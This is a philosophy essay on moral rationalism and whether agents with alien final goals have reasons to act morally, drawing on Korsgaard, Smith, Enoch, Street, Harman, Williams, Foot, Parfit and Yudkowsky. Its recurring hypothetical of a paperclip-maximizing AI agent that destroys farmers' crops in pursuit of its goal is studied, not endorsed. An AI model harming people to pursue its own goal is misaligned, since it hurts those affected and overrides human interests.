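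Korsgaard therefore tries to show that reasons cannot be private, relying on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language that only one person could understand. If a word meant whatever sensation made me feel like using it, I could never use it wrongly, and a word that nobody can misuse means nothing. Korsgaard thinks the same holds for reasons. An agent must be able to go wrong about a reason, so having one is like being under a law, and a law I can give myself is one I can also give to others. Ordinary life seems to support her. If you call my name in the street, I can walk on, but I will feel I owe you an excuse.

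She then imagines that a stranger is tormenting you and you ask him how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realises that he would resent it, not just dislike it. He would think that his tormentor ought to stop because *he* objects. If his objection can oblige other people simply because he is a person, your objection can oblige him.

This argument is strong against most real tormentors. A slave-owner who would be outraged if pirates enslaved him believes that a person's objection to slavery obliges others, so he has to explain why his slaves' objections do not oblige him. He will probably appeal to some difference between himself and them, which his critics can then attack. But the argument relies on a claim he makes on his own behalf, and not every agent makes such claims.

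### Can Caligula refuse?

Allan Gibbard replied to Korsgaard's lectures in his paper *Morality as consistency in living* (1999). He also introduced the hardest test case for her argument, a Caligula who is sadistic but perfectly consistent.

This Caligula can accept the first four steps. When he feels like burning a village, he steps back, asks whether he should, and endorses the desire because the fire will cause great suffering. His practical identity is something like "scourge of mankind". At the fifth step, he can grant that he values his own reflective nature, since he could not plan anything without it. Then a victim asks how he would like it if someone did this to him. He would hate it, but he need not think that his tormentor ought to stop. If a rival with the same tastes put him on the rack, he would fight to get free while thinking that the rival had every reason to keep turning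 the wheel. He holds no one to a rule that he breaks himself, so the question does not expose a double standard.

Korsgaard says that her argument could fail only if the tormentor heard the victim's words as mere noise, because anyone who understands them has already admitted that tormentor and victim are both people. Caligula does admit this. He torments people rather than rocks because people can suffer, and he would not enjoy his victim's begging if he thought it was noise. He also sees that she has an excellent reason to want him to stop. He denies only that it is a reason for *him*, and he can do so while understanding every word she says. Wittgenstein's argument does not show that he must accept her reason as his own, because Caligula's reasons are not private in the relevant sense. He could explain them to anybody, and another sadist could adopt them.

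Two of Korsgaard's own qualifications also help Caligula. She notes that, strictly speaking, other people's needs are candidates for being reasons, just as our own inclinations are, so Caligula can consider the victim's plea and reject it. She also says that obligations from our humanity need not always outweigh those from our other identities. So even if every step of her argument were sound, it would show that Caligula has *some* reason to stop, but he might still have more reason to continue.

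The argument may not even apply to the paperclip agent. If that agent counts, plans and digs without ever asking whether its goal gives it a reason to act, it is more like the dog than the doctor. It doesn't contradict itself, because it has never endorsed anything. If it does ask, it can answer as Caligula does.

### Would fully rational agents all want the same things?

Michael Smith tried to show that some reasons apply to everyone, without claiming that wicked people contradict themselves. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that facts about what we have reason to do are facts about what all fully rational agents would want. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he restates that theory and explains why he no longer thinks his defence of it works.

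Smith took his account of full rationality largely from Bernard Williams. As Sobel (1999) describes it in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining the options vividly. Smith added that the agent's desires should be coherent and unified, and not distorted by depression or apathy. None of these conditions mentions kindness, so if every agent who met them wanted people to flourish, that would be a discovery rather than a consequence of how Smith defined "rational".

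Smith wants convergence because a coherent set of desires can still be arbitrary. He imagines that everybody alive happens to want just one thing, that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would be an accident, because people in another possible world might all want something else, and the moral facts there would be different. To rule this out, he requires agreement among every possible agent whose desires would survive rational criticism.

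On Smith's theory, reasons exist only if all fully rational agents would converge in what they want. If even one possible Caligula would still want others to suffer after perfect deliberation, they do not converge, and nobody has a reason to do anything. Caligula has no reason to stop, and his victims have no reason to run away. Sobel makes this objection with the example of a woman who deliberates exactly as Smith recommends, and then learns that other rational agents have ended up wanting different things. On Smith's view, she has lost her reason to avoid pain, and even her reason to choose an ice cream she likes over one that disgusts her.

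Sobel considers a weaker version, on which an agent has a reason to do a particular thing if all rational agents would want to do it in her circumstances. Disagreement about one thing would then not remove reasons to do other things. Sobel rejects this version too. Even on this version, if Caligula would never want to relieve anyone's suffering, then nobody has a reason to relieve it.

Smith had a good answer to the worry that tastes differ. He likes beer and somebody else likes wine, but both can agree that a person who likes wine has a reason to go to the wine bar, because they treat liking wine as part of that person's circumstances. Sobel points out that this works only for desires we regard as mere tastes. He borrows a contrast from Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in any situation where he would like it. But Gibbard wants not to be cruel even in a situation where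 he would want to be cruel. If rational agents treated cruelty like spinach, they might all agree that someone with Caligula's desires should torture people. To get the result he wanted, Smith needed all rational agents, including Caligula, to agree on which desires are mere tastes and to share the same ideals.

Smith expected careful reasoners to come to want the same things because he thought that arguing about what is desirable improves people's beliefs about it, and that their desires follow. He now says that this hope fails, and he illustrates why with two imaginary philosophers. Shinger reasons carefully and becomes a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do overall. Shcanlon reasons just as carefully and becomes a contractualist, whose morality rests on principles that people could justify to one another. Each has considered the other's premises and found grounds for rejecting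 them. To know whether one of them starts from bad premises, and which one, we would already need to know what is desirable. Smith cannot use that knowledge to pick out the ideal reasoners, because he wanted to establish what is desirable from their agreement. He concedes that, if we go only by the arguments in his book, this problem suggests that moral rationalism is false.

Smith has since tried another argument. He argues that an agent, like a parasite, is a kind of thing that comes with its own standard of success. A good parasite feeds well off its host, and we can say this without approving of parasites. We can likewise rank agents by how well they do what agents do. An ideal agent reliably knows and does what it has reason to do in any situation it might face. Smith thinks we can choose between rival theories of what agents have reason to do by asking which makes the fewest extra assumptions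 and which gives ideal agents the most robust abilities. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), he claims to derive two moral principles from the nature of agency. One resembles a deontological principle, which restricts how we may treat people, and the other resembles a consequentialist principle, which tells us to bring about good results.

Caligula looks like a very good agent by part of this standard, since he forms true beliefs and gets what he wants. To rank him below a kind agent with the same skills, Smith has to show that kindness makes an agent better *as an agent*. The comparison with parasites makes this harder to believe, because nobody thinks a parasite is defective for not caring about its host.

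### Agents and shmagents

Korsgaard and the later Smith both try to derive standards for everyone from what it is to be an agent. David Enoch calls this approach constitutivism and describes it in *Shmagency revisited* (2011) as the hope of grounding normativity in aims or standards that are part of what action and agency are. His objection, first made in 2006, starts from the fact that we can always ask why we should care about such standards.

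The rules of chess are part of what chess is. A player who moves her pawns backwards is not playing chess, but she may not mind. She can say that she is playing shmess, which is like chess except for how the pawns move. The rules of chess give her a reason to move her pawns forwards only if she has a reason to play chess. Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, which is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever the constitutivist says is essential to agency. Suppose Korsgaard convinces Caligula that only someone who values humanity truly acts. Caligula can reply that he will give up acting and shmact instead, and he can still burn the village.

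Some constitutivists answer that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. We can stop playing chess, but anyone who asks whether he has a reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons, which is what agents do. Enoch objects that being unable to leave a game does not give us a reason to care about playing it well. A prisoner forced to play chess every day, for example, may not care whether he loses.

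A second answer is that constitutivists do not need to show that anyone has a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if there were no reason to be one. Similarly, a man who had no good reason to become a father still has to feed his child. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also holds that philosophers have overrated Enoch's objection, and traces the problem to a mistake both sides make about where the standards of agency get their authority.

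The second answer seems right as far as it goes. If all reasons come from agency, it is unfair to demand a further reason for being an agent. But the answer applies only to agents, so its reach depends on how the constitutivist defines "agent". If being an agent just means having goals and taking the means to them, then Caligula is one, but no moral requirement seems to follow. If it also means valuing other people's humanity, then moral requirements do follow, but they do not apply to Caligula, who is only a shmagent. A constitutivist needs a definition that includes Caligula and still implies moral requirements. Korsgaard hoped to get one by basing agency on the ability to reflect.

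### Street's answer

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that an agent's reasons come from its own standpoint, but she denies that every standpoint leads to morality. An agent's evaluative standpoint consists of everything it takes to be valuable or to count as a reason. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, explain that her theory centres on what follows from such a standpoint. On this theory, an agent has a reason to do something if this follows from its standpoint together with the facts.

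An agent can therefore be wrong about its reasons. Suppose Caligula exiles a senator to a remote farm, expecting him to be miserable there, but the senator has always longed to keep bees. Caligula thought he had a reason to send him there, but he didn't, and an adviser could correct him. When Caligula burns the village, however, he is right about what will happen and what follows from his values, so Street concludes that he makes no mistake.

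Street thinks Korsgaard goes wrong by asking an agent to step back from all its values at once. Street's doctor can answer whether her profession matters by appealing to other things she values. But if she sets aside all her values to ask whether it matters what human beings do at all, she has no standard left by which to answer. The question then has no answer, so she does not have to say yes. If she returns to her values, she will find that she cares about human beings, but Caligula will not find that he cares about them when he returns to his.

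On Street's view, most people have reasons to be kind because of what human beings happen to care about, which is similar from one person to the next. If they had started from different values, they would have had different reasons. As with the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, Street suspects that we are not really imagining the agent described. We easily picture an ordinary cruel man instead, who is lonely or frightened, loves a sister, and would be ashamed of himself if he thought for long enough. That man probably does have reasons to stop, and the historical Caligula may have been like him.

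Real people's values often conflict, which causes a different problem for Street. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that when an agent makes conflicting judgements, the constructivist must implausibly deny that the agent has any reason for any of her options. A tyrant who half pities his victims might then have no reason to spare them and no reason to kill them. The ideally coherent Caligula is an easier case for the theory because his judgements don't conflict.

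Most readers will still feel that the agony of people in a burning village is a reason for Caligula to put out the fire, whatever he cares about. Street has to reject that conviction, though she later looked for at least one practical conclusion that would follow from every standpoint. She started from the problem that anyone who loves anything, including Caligula, will eventually lose it.

If Street is right about Caligula, we have to give up the comforting thought that he has overlooked something. We still have reasons to oppose him, because our reasons depend on our standpoint, not his. We can hate what he does, call him cruel, hide his victims and lock him up. We should not expect to talk him out of his goal by getting him to think harder, though an argument might change his plans if he has a fact wrong. He could say the same of us, since on Street's view we make no mistake either when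 we care about the village.

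## Can an agent act wrongly if it has no reason to act otherwise?

Street concluded that Caligula has no reason to spare the village. Most people would still say that he acts wrongly when he burns it, and the farmers would say the same of the agent that digs up their wheat. That verdict conflicts with three claims, each of which looks plausible by itself:

1. *Wrongness implies reasons.* Whoever acts wrongly has a reason not to act that way.
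2. *Reasons depend on concerns.* An agent has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead it there from what it already cares about.
3. *Some agents don't care.* Some agents care about nothing that would give them a reason to do what morality requires.

If an agent's reasons depend on what it cares about, an agent that cares only about paperclips has no reason to leave the farmers' wheat alone. And if an act is wrong only when the agent has a reason not to do it, the agent does nothing wrong by digging the wheat up. So the farmers must either take back their verdict that it acted wrongly or reject one of these two claims. The philosopher David Brink discussed a puzzle of this form in *A Puzzle about the Rational Authority of Morality* (1992).

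The claim that if an act is wrong, the agent has some reason not to do it is a mild version of moral rationalism, since other reasons can outweigh that one. If a friend told you that it would be wrong to read your sister's letters, but that there was no reason at all not to read them, you would probably wonder what he meant by "wrong".

Korsgaard, and Smith in his early work, hoped to show that enough reflection would lead any agent to care about others, but Caligula seems to be a counterexample to both arguments. The remaining options are to withdraw the judgment that he acts wrongly, to accept that an agent can act wrongly without having a reason to act otherwise, or to accept that some reasons do not depend on what an agent cares about.

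### Withdrawing the verdict

The philosopher Gilbert Harman accepted all three claims in a 1975 paper, which later appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman 2015). He withdrew only the part of the verdict he called the inner judgement, such as "he ought not to do it" or "it was wrong of him to do it". Harman argued that an inner judgement implies that the agent has reasons to act differently and that the speaker endorses those reasons. He also assumed that such reasons come from the agent's own goals, desires and intentions. It follows that we can properly make inner judgements only about people whom our moral considerations could motivate.

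One of Harman's examples is close to the farmers' situation. Intelligent beings from outer space land on Earth and do not care at all whether they hurt us. Harman found it odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to do so. He thought we would instead judge them to be terrible enemies, to be driven off or even destroyed.

Another example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting the members of the "family" and despising everyone else. His job today is to kill a bank manager called Bernard J. Ortcutt. Moral arguments would only amuse him, though he might listen if we told him he was likely to get caught. Harman called it "a misuse of language" to say that this man ought not to kill Ortcutt. We can still say that he is a criminal and that the police should hunt him down.

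Harman distinguished the moral "ought" from three others. Detectives waiting at the bank may say that the killer ought to arrive soon, meaning that they expect him. They may say that he ought to use the back door, meaning that it would suit his purposes. They may also say that people ought not to go around killing bank managers, meaning only that such killings are terrible. None of these remarks implies that the killer has a reason to spare Ortcutt.

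Harman thought that "it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak. He thought it sounds this way because Hitler's actions showed that he was beyond the reach of the moral considerations we would appeal to, rather than because the crime was so large. He compared Hitler with Stalin, who also killed millions. Someone might think that Stalin dreaded the killing but went ahead because he expected an even greater disaster otherwise. Harman found it less odd to say that it was wrong of Stalin, seen this way, to do what he did.

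Harman allowed us to call Hitler evil, and even to say that what Hitler did was wrong, because that evaluates the act and implies nothing about Hitler's reasons. On his view, the farmers can likewise call the digging wrong and the agent their enemy, but they cannot say that it is wrong *of the agent* to dig. The problem is that this view requires a large difference between "what he did was wrong" and "it was wrong of him to do it", and most people hear no important difference.

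Harman's answer is also harder to accept about human beings than about visitors from space. He imagined two societies with hereditary slavery. In one, the owners hold principles that count against slavery, but a myth that slaves are less than human keeps them from noticing. We can tell these owners that they ought to free their slaves. In the other society, nothing in the owners' shared morality counts against slavery. Harman thought we could call that society unjust and say that slavery ought not to exist there, but not that it was wrong of the owners to keep slaves. He thought such a society unlikely, since treating people differently according to their birth is arbitrary and people feel some pressure to make their attitudes coherent. But he accepted that self-interest and habit could outweigh that pressure.

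### Lomasky's objection

Loren Lomasky agreed that it is odd to tell the gangster that he ought not to kill Ortcutt. But in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Lomasky argued that the remark is only pointless, whereas Harman's argument required it to be logically defective.

Lomasky suggested that a remark really is defective if it tells a station wagon that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian. He thought the same of criticising a man with brain damage who strokes a child's hair in a park and cannot understand that this might frighten the child. No remark about what they ought to do could influence the car or the man. But if we tell the gangster, "We all have our jobs to do, so you ought to get it over with," he will understand us and agree, and he may even set off with more enthusiasm. So "you ought to kill Ortcutt" makes sense when said to him. If a sentence makes sense, its denial normally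 does too, so "you ought not to kill Ortcutt" should also make sense.

Lomasky also imagined discussing the gangster with a follower of Kant. The Kantian is horrified by the planned murder, but he believes that people must keep their promises, and the gangster agreed to a contract. Telling the Kantian that the gangster ought not to kill Ortcutt could settle his doubts, so the remark has a point. Since the remark is about the same gangster, it should also make sense when we say it to the gangster himself.

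Lomasky thought the enormity of Hitler's crime was enough to make such a mild statement about him sound wrong. You would also sound absurd if your friend ran over a pedestrian and you calmly said that, in your opinion, killing pedestrians is wrong, though nobody doubts that your friend can respond to moral reasons.

Harman's theory can handle "you ought to kill Ortcutt". He treated the moral "ought" as a four-place relation, Ought(A, D, C, M), which means roughly that, given considerations C and agent A's motivating attitudes M, D is the act A has the best reasons to do. Relative to his loyalty to the "family", the gangster ought to kill Ortcutt, and denying this is intelligible but false. Harman rejects an "ought not" relative to attitudes the gangster lacks. But Harman had offered our sense of what sounds odd as evidence for the theory, and Lomasky objected that Harman could not then use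 the theory to explain away evidence against it.

I think Lomasky is right that the oddity does not show that the gangster has no reason to spare Ortcutt. But he does not show that the gangster has one either, so the puzzle remains unsolved.

As further evidence, Harman suggested that the attitudes people share are intentions to keep an implicit agreement, reached by a sort of bargaining. This would explain why we think a doctor must not cut up one patient to save five others. Everyone gains from a ban on harming people, but the rich and strong would lose by a strict duty to help, so the bargain includes a strong ban and only a weak duty. Lomasky replied, following Christopher New, that a strong but poor man gains little from a ban on harming a weak but rich one. He added that a theory of natural rights can explain why not harming takes priority over helping without appealing to a bargain.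 Harman answered in *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights* (1980) that relativism offers the only plausible foundation for such rights. But even if our morality began as a bargain among human beings, it might still condemn what outsiders do.

### The agent's standards and the judge's

In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) gave an argument that relies less on how sentences sound. He also distinguished two kinds of relativism that are easy to confuse. Relativism about agents is the view that different agents can be subject to different moral demands without any more basic moral demand that applies to both and explains the difference. Relativism about judgements is the view that a moral judgement refers implicitly to some person, group or set of standards, much as "tall" refers to a comparison class, so that someone can be tall for a man but not for a basketball player.

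A farmer could be a relativist about judgements and still condemn the paperclip agent. She would mean that the digging is wrong by her own standards, and that view allows her to apply those standards to an agent that rejects them. But relativism about agents threatens her verdict, because it implies that her standards might not apply to the agent.

Harman based relativism about agents on two assumptions. The first is that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or would accept it if not for ignorance of the facts, a failure to think something through, or a defect such as confusion or mental illness. The second is that people with none of these failings can still differ in the demands they accept, even the most basic ones. His example was professional criminals who have no qualms about killing for gain. He was inclined to think that some of them are well informed, sane and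 not stupid. If so, the demand not to kill applies to most of us but not to them.

An obvious objection is that if a demand applies to one person and not another, there must be a reason, and that reason would itself be a moral principle covering both. Harman replied that the demand applies to only one of them because, given what each already accepts, it is rational for one to accept it and not for the other. He held that this explanation is not a moral one, and that the only demand on both people is to be rational.

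Harman defended the first assumption by comparing morality with law. A law applies to everyone in a certain place, whether or not they have any reason to obey it, but he thought that a moral demand always comes with a compelling reason. He admitted that he might not be able to prove this. In a later note, *Relativism Truth and Testing*, he said that part of what he meant by a moral framework applying to someone was that she has strong reasons to follow it. This clarifies his position but gives no new argument to someone who thinks morality could apply to an agent that has no reason to care.

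### The man who does not care about his wife

The British philosopher Bernard Williams focused less than Harman on the word "ought" and more on what we add by telling someone he has a reason. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argued that people have only internal reasons, meaning reasons they could reach by sound deliberation from their existing motives. He counted loyalties, projects and emotional habits among these motives, and his account of deliberation, which Smith borrowed, allows for imagination. An agent can therefore have a reason he has not noticed. It is often unclear which reasons he could reach, because there is no sharp limit to what imagination might lead him to see.

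Williams illustrated the alternative with Owen Wingrave, a character from Henry James. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thought that a reason must be something a person could act on. For the family's reason to lead Owen to enlist, he would have to deliberate correctly and so come to believe in it and be moved by it. But Williams could not see how deliberation could give Owen a new motive without starting from one he already had. He concluded that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. The *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1998) presents Williams's view as a rejection of Kant's view that simply knowing an act to be right gives us a reason to do it.

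*Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (Williams 1989) applies the view to a man who treats his wife badly. We tell him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, namely that she is his wife. He says he does not care, and after trying everything we can think of, we find that he is telling the truth. Williams accepted that we can call this man selfish, sexist or brutal, and say that it would be better if he were nicer to her. But he asked what more we would be saying if we also said that the man had a reason to be nicer.

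Williams himself noted that blame raises a difficulty for this view. In a passage quoted in Gardner's *Why Blame?*, he observed that we seem able to blame a husband for neglecting his wife even if nothing in his motives would lead him to care about her. If we blame people only for ignoring reasons they had, the husband must have had a reason that did not depend on his motives. *Blame Without Reasons* (Ng 2022) describes this as a conflict between Williams's theory and the range of people we ordinarily blame.

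Williams's solution is about people who lack a particular concern but want the respect of others. Suppose a husband does not care that his wife is lonely, but does care what his brother thinks of him. His brother blames him, speaking as if he already had a reason to be kinder. He may not have had one before, but he does now, because being kinder would win back his brother's respect. In time he may come to care about his wife's loneliness for its own sake. Williams called such blame *proleptic*, meaning that the blamer treats the reason as already there and may thereby help to create it. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, examines how wanting another person's respect enables blame to change people.

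Parents do something similar. Harman had noticed that we often tell children what they ought to do as if they were already sensitive to moral considerations, in order to make them so. We are usually comfortable doing this with children. It seems less honest with an adult, because the brother tells the husband that he had a reason when, on Williams's theory, he may not have had one.

Proleptic blame also depends on the agent wanting other people's respect. Caligula does not want his victims' respect, and the paperclip agent does not want anybody's. Williams thought we tend to regard people who are indifferent to everyone's reactions as hopeless or dangerous, rather than as suitable objects of blame. Gardner believes at least some blame would still be justified even if there were no external reasons. If he is right, Williams's followers could blame more people than Williams thought.

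### Wrong without a reason

The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued that an act can be wrong even if the agent has no reason to avoid it. Her paper *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) takes its title from Kant's distinction between hypothetical and categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative tells you what to do given something you want, such as "take the early train if you want to be there by noon". If you don't want to be there by noon, we withdraw the advice. A categorical imperative applies to you whatever you want. Moral demands seem to be categorical, since we don't withdraw "you ought not to kill him" when we learn how much the killer wants to.

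Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette also apply to people regardless of what they want. One such rule is that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person. A guest who thinks this is silly still breaks the rule when she writes back "I'd love to come", yet hardly anyone thinks the rule by itself gives her a reason to write differently. So a rule can apply to people without giving them a reason to follow it. Foot thought nobody had shown morality to be different in this respect. She wrote that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it can be "convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

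Brink defended a similar position as a moral realist in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). He later named the two features that Foot had separated. Moral demands are *inescapable* if they apply to people regardless of what they want, and they have *authority* if they give people reasons. Brink thought we should take seriously the amoralist, who admits that an act is wrong and asks why he should care. If wrongness implied reasons by definition, his question would be confused, but it seems to be a real question.

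On this answer, the farmers can say the agent is wrong to dig up the wheat even if it has no reason to stop. Harman would object that we don't use "ought" this way. He thought that if a law requires something you have no reason to do, you are legally *obliged* to do it, but we would not say that you legally *ought* to. Foot's example counts against him, because people do say that a guest should reply in the third person even when she does not care. Harman could answer that they are quoting a rule without endorsing it, as when someone says that a Christian ought to turn the other cheek and then announces he will hit back. But the farmers endorse the rule against starving people, and if Foot is right, they can apply it to the agent without claiming that the agent has a reason to follow it.

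This answer seems to take away some of morality's importance. If the agent asks why it should care that it is acting wrongly, the farmers may have nothing to tell it, just as they may have nothing to tell the guest. Foot thought that morality could do without an answer to this question. She observed that the people who defended Leningrad during the siege did not worry that their devotion to the city depended on what they happened to care about. She compared moral people to volunteers in a fight for justice, and thought that calling them conscripts added nothing. This describes the farmers well, though it will not satisfy someone who wanted to show that the agent was making a mistake.

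Foot herself later rejected the view. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that acting well is part of being rational for a human, because of how humans live. Similarly, a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt is defective as a wolf. If she is right, the cruel husband might have a reason to be kinder. But her argument would not help the farmers, because the paperclip agent is not a human and does not live like one.

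### Reasons that do not depend on what one wants

The puzzle may come from an ambiguity in the word "reason", which William Frankena had suggested can mean either something that motivates an agent or something that justifies an act. Wrongness might then imply only justifying reasons, while only motivating reasons depend on what an agent cares about. Harman replied that nobody had given evidence of this ambiguity. He also thought that the explanation of justifying reasons would be circular. If a justifying reason is a reason to think that one ought to do something, and thinking that one ought to do it is thinking that one has a reason to do it, we have not learned what a justifying reason is.

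Parfit and Scanlon avoid this circle by not defining reasons. They say that a reason for an act is something that counts in favour of it, and that we cannot explain this idea in more basic terms. They also reject the claim that reasons depend on concerns. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit added another case to his agony argument. A woman has deliberated carefully and still has no wish to take a medicine that would give her many more happy years. Williams would have to say that she has no reason to take it. Parfit thought that she plainly does, and he came to suspect that Williams lacked the concept of a reason that he was using.

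Scanlon discussed the cruel husband in *What We Owe to Each Other*. Williams lets us call the man inconsiderate and brutal. Scanlon pointed out that these words accuse him of a deficiency, that of failing to be moved by things that ought to move him, such as his wife's unhappiness. But if her unhappiness gives him no reason to act differently, Scanlon asked, why is it a deficiency not to see it as one? A defender of Williams can reply that we are judging the man by our own standards. A man without a sense of humour also lacks something, and we may avoid his company because of it, but it does not follow that he has a reason to laugh.

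Scanlon also argued from how we think about our own reasons. A driver who stops for an injured child usually thinks that she would have had a reason to stop even if she had not cared. If so, she should think that any other driver on that road has the same reason. I find this more persuasive than the argument about deficiency because it shows that many of us already believe in external reasons, though it does not show that the belief is true. Street could reply that the driver is expressing a very firm value of her own, which a driver with completely different values would not have to share.

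Anyone who accepts external reasons also has to explain what makes claims about them true and how we can know about them. Parfit compared truths about reasons to those of mathematics, which we discover by thinking rather than by observing causes and effects. Critics find this mysterious, although they usually accept mathematics. Williams's puzzle about Owen Wingrave also remains, since it is unclear how an agent could come to act on a reason unconnected to anything it cares about. John McDowell suggested that a person might come to see such a reason through a change of heart, as people sometimes come to appreciate a kind of music, and that the reason would have been there all along. The husband could change in this way, but the paperclip agent, as described, never will, so the reason would apply to it forever without having any effect.

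Even if the farmers' hunger gives the agent a reason to stop, the agent might have a stronger reason to continue. Parfit thought that we often have sufficient reason to favour ourselves or people close to us over the greater good of strangers. But the agent could not use this excuse, because paperclips are not good for it or for anyone it loves. On Parfit's view, wanting paperclips gives it no reason to make them. If he is right about reasons, the farmers have a strong case that the agent is making a mistake as well as doing wrong. They do not need his theory to say only that it does wrong, because Foot's and Brink's answer already allows that.

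## Do agents with different final goals disagree about what is right, or only differ?

If Foot and Brink are right, the farmers can call the digging wrong even though the agent has no reason to stop. Suppose the agent answers, "No, it is right, because there will be more paperclips." If it uses "right" to mean "leads to more paperclips", its answer is true, and the farmers can accept it while still calling the digging wrong. The two sides then only seem to contradict each other, and neither need be mistaken. In the same way, an American may say that a shop is on the first floor and an Englishman that it is on the ground floor, though they agree where the shop is.

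Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a view of this second kind in a series of posts in the summer of 2008. He thinks a paperclip maximizer does not disagree with us about what is right. It can know what is right as well as we do, or better, and not care.

### What Yudkowsky means by "right"

*The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky's main statement of the theory, holds that "right" names one particular standard for judging acts and outcomes. Humans roughly share the standard, but nobody can write it down in full. Yudkowsky recommends William Frankena's list as a partial account of what it favours, including life, happiness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a just distribution of goods. The full standard also weighs these things against one another, and people can use the word "right" competently all their lives without knowing how it does so.

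Yudkowsky rejects the view that an act is right if it satisfies our preferences, though his own view may sound similar. If you drag a child off the train tracks and someone asks what made this right, he thinks you should point to the living child, not to a fact about your brain. He also imagines a man called Gary who refuses a pill because it would change what he wants without changing what is right. A critic replied that this proves little, since Gary would also refuse if he cared only about getting what he currently wants.

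For Yudkowsky, "wrong" as we use it names the standard we have now, so cruelty would still be wrong even if a drug in the water made everyone enjoy it. Philosophers call a word that keeps its reference in this way a rigid designator. Yudkowsky therefore differs from a relativist like Harman, although both accept that agents can have different standards. Yudkowsky would say that the wire mill produces paperclips, not that it is "right for the agent".

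Some readers objected that if "right" names just one of the many standards a species might have had, humans were astonishingly lucky to end up caring about that one. Yudkowsky denies that this was luck. On his theory, we gave the word its meaning by using it for what we care about, so the two were bound to match, just as the metal bar that once defined the metre was bound to be a metre long. But creatures that had evolved to eat their babies could say the same about their own word for what they care about, so the match gives us no advantage over them.

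### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky illustrates the theory with a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), about a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles. Its members agree that heaps of 23 and 29 are correct, but they cannot say why, and they quarrel about larger ones. Three thousand years ago, a leader called Biko declared a heap of 91 correct. His followers copied it for centuries, until educated people came to feel that 91 was incorrect and scattered the heaps. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, and even the defenders of 1,957 conceded.

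The sorters do not realise that their correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles. Since 91 is 7 × 13, Biko was wrong by his own standard. The philosopher's heaps of 19 and 103 pebbles amounted to a proof that a heap of 1,957 is incorrect, because 19 × 103 is 1,957. The sorters quarrelled because large numbers are hard to factorise, and they did make progress. Their quarrels therefore don't support the Heap Relativists, the sorters who conclude that opinions about heaps merely drift and that no heap is really incorrect.

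Most sorters, who are about to build artificial minds, make a different mistake. They assume that any sufficiently clever mind would refuse to make a heap of 8. A clever machine would discover that 8 is not prime, but it might want heaps of 8 anyway. We are in a similar position, since we can check that 1,957 is not prime but feel no urge to scatter a heap of that size. We do not disagree with the sorters about which heaps are correct in their sense, and we have not overlooked anything about pebbles. Yudkowsky thinks that a paperclip maximizer could likewise know about right and wrong without being motivated by that knowledge.

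Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares use a similar parable in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), about birds who feel that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book, one bird worries that nests must be arbitrary if aliens don't care about the stones. Another answers that thirteen really is correct, and that an alien with other aims "is not disagreeing with us". Yudkowsky took the same position in 2008.

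She also compares caring about nests with preferring vanilla bird seed, which makes her position less clear. Thirteen is prime whether or not anyone cares, but vanilla is tastier only to those who like it. The farmers can say that the digging is wrong if wrongness is like not being prime, but they should add "to us" if it is like the taste of vanilla. Her comparison with humour fits the theory better. An alien could learn to calculate which jokes have the complicated property that the birds call funny, though it would never enjoy one. In the same way, according to the supplement, a machine that wanted only tiny titanium cubes could do very well in a written ethics exam.

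In a passage of the book reproduced on *iabied misc discussion thread*, a page on the rationalist forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky and Soares also draw a prediction from the parable: most powerful artificial minds built by anything like current methods would not choose a future full of happy, free people. A reader objects that even if human-friendly goals are a narrow target, that alone doesn't show that the builders will miss it. This dispute is about how common different goals will be, and it doesn't settle whether agents with different goals disagree about what is right.

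### Bob and Sally

Chappell objected that Yudkowsky's theory makes ordinary moral disagreement impossible. Suppose Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If Bob means only that his own standard prohibits abortion, Sally does not contradict him by saying that hers allows it. Since Bob and Sally clearly disagree, Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky's theory was not about morality.

Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) that two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them could be wrong about it. He thought Chappell had overlooked how easily Bob could be wrong about his own standard, which is not a list of verdicts that Bob can read off. Yudkowsky compared it to a Turing machine, a very simple imaginary computer. This one has just six states and two symbols, but it writes about 4.6 × 10^1439 ones before it stops.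 Someone could read its instructions in a minute and have no idea what it would do.

Yudkowsky describes several ways for Bob to go wrong about abortion:

- He may falsely believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. Correcting this might change his instrumental goals but not his final ones.
- He may have decided what counts as a person while confused about consciousness. If he understood consciousness better, he would say something different about whose lives matter for their own sake.
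- He may have rejected his Christian upbringing as a moral guide, but it may still influence how he weighs the considerations.
- He may believe that God's word settles what is right, and so accept rules that he would drop if he lost that belief.

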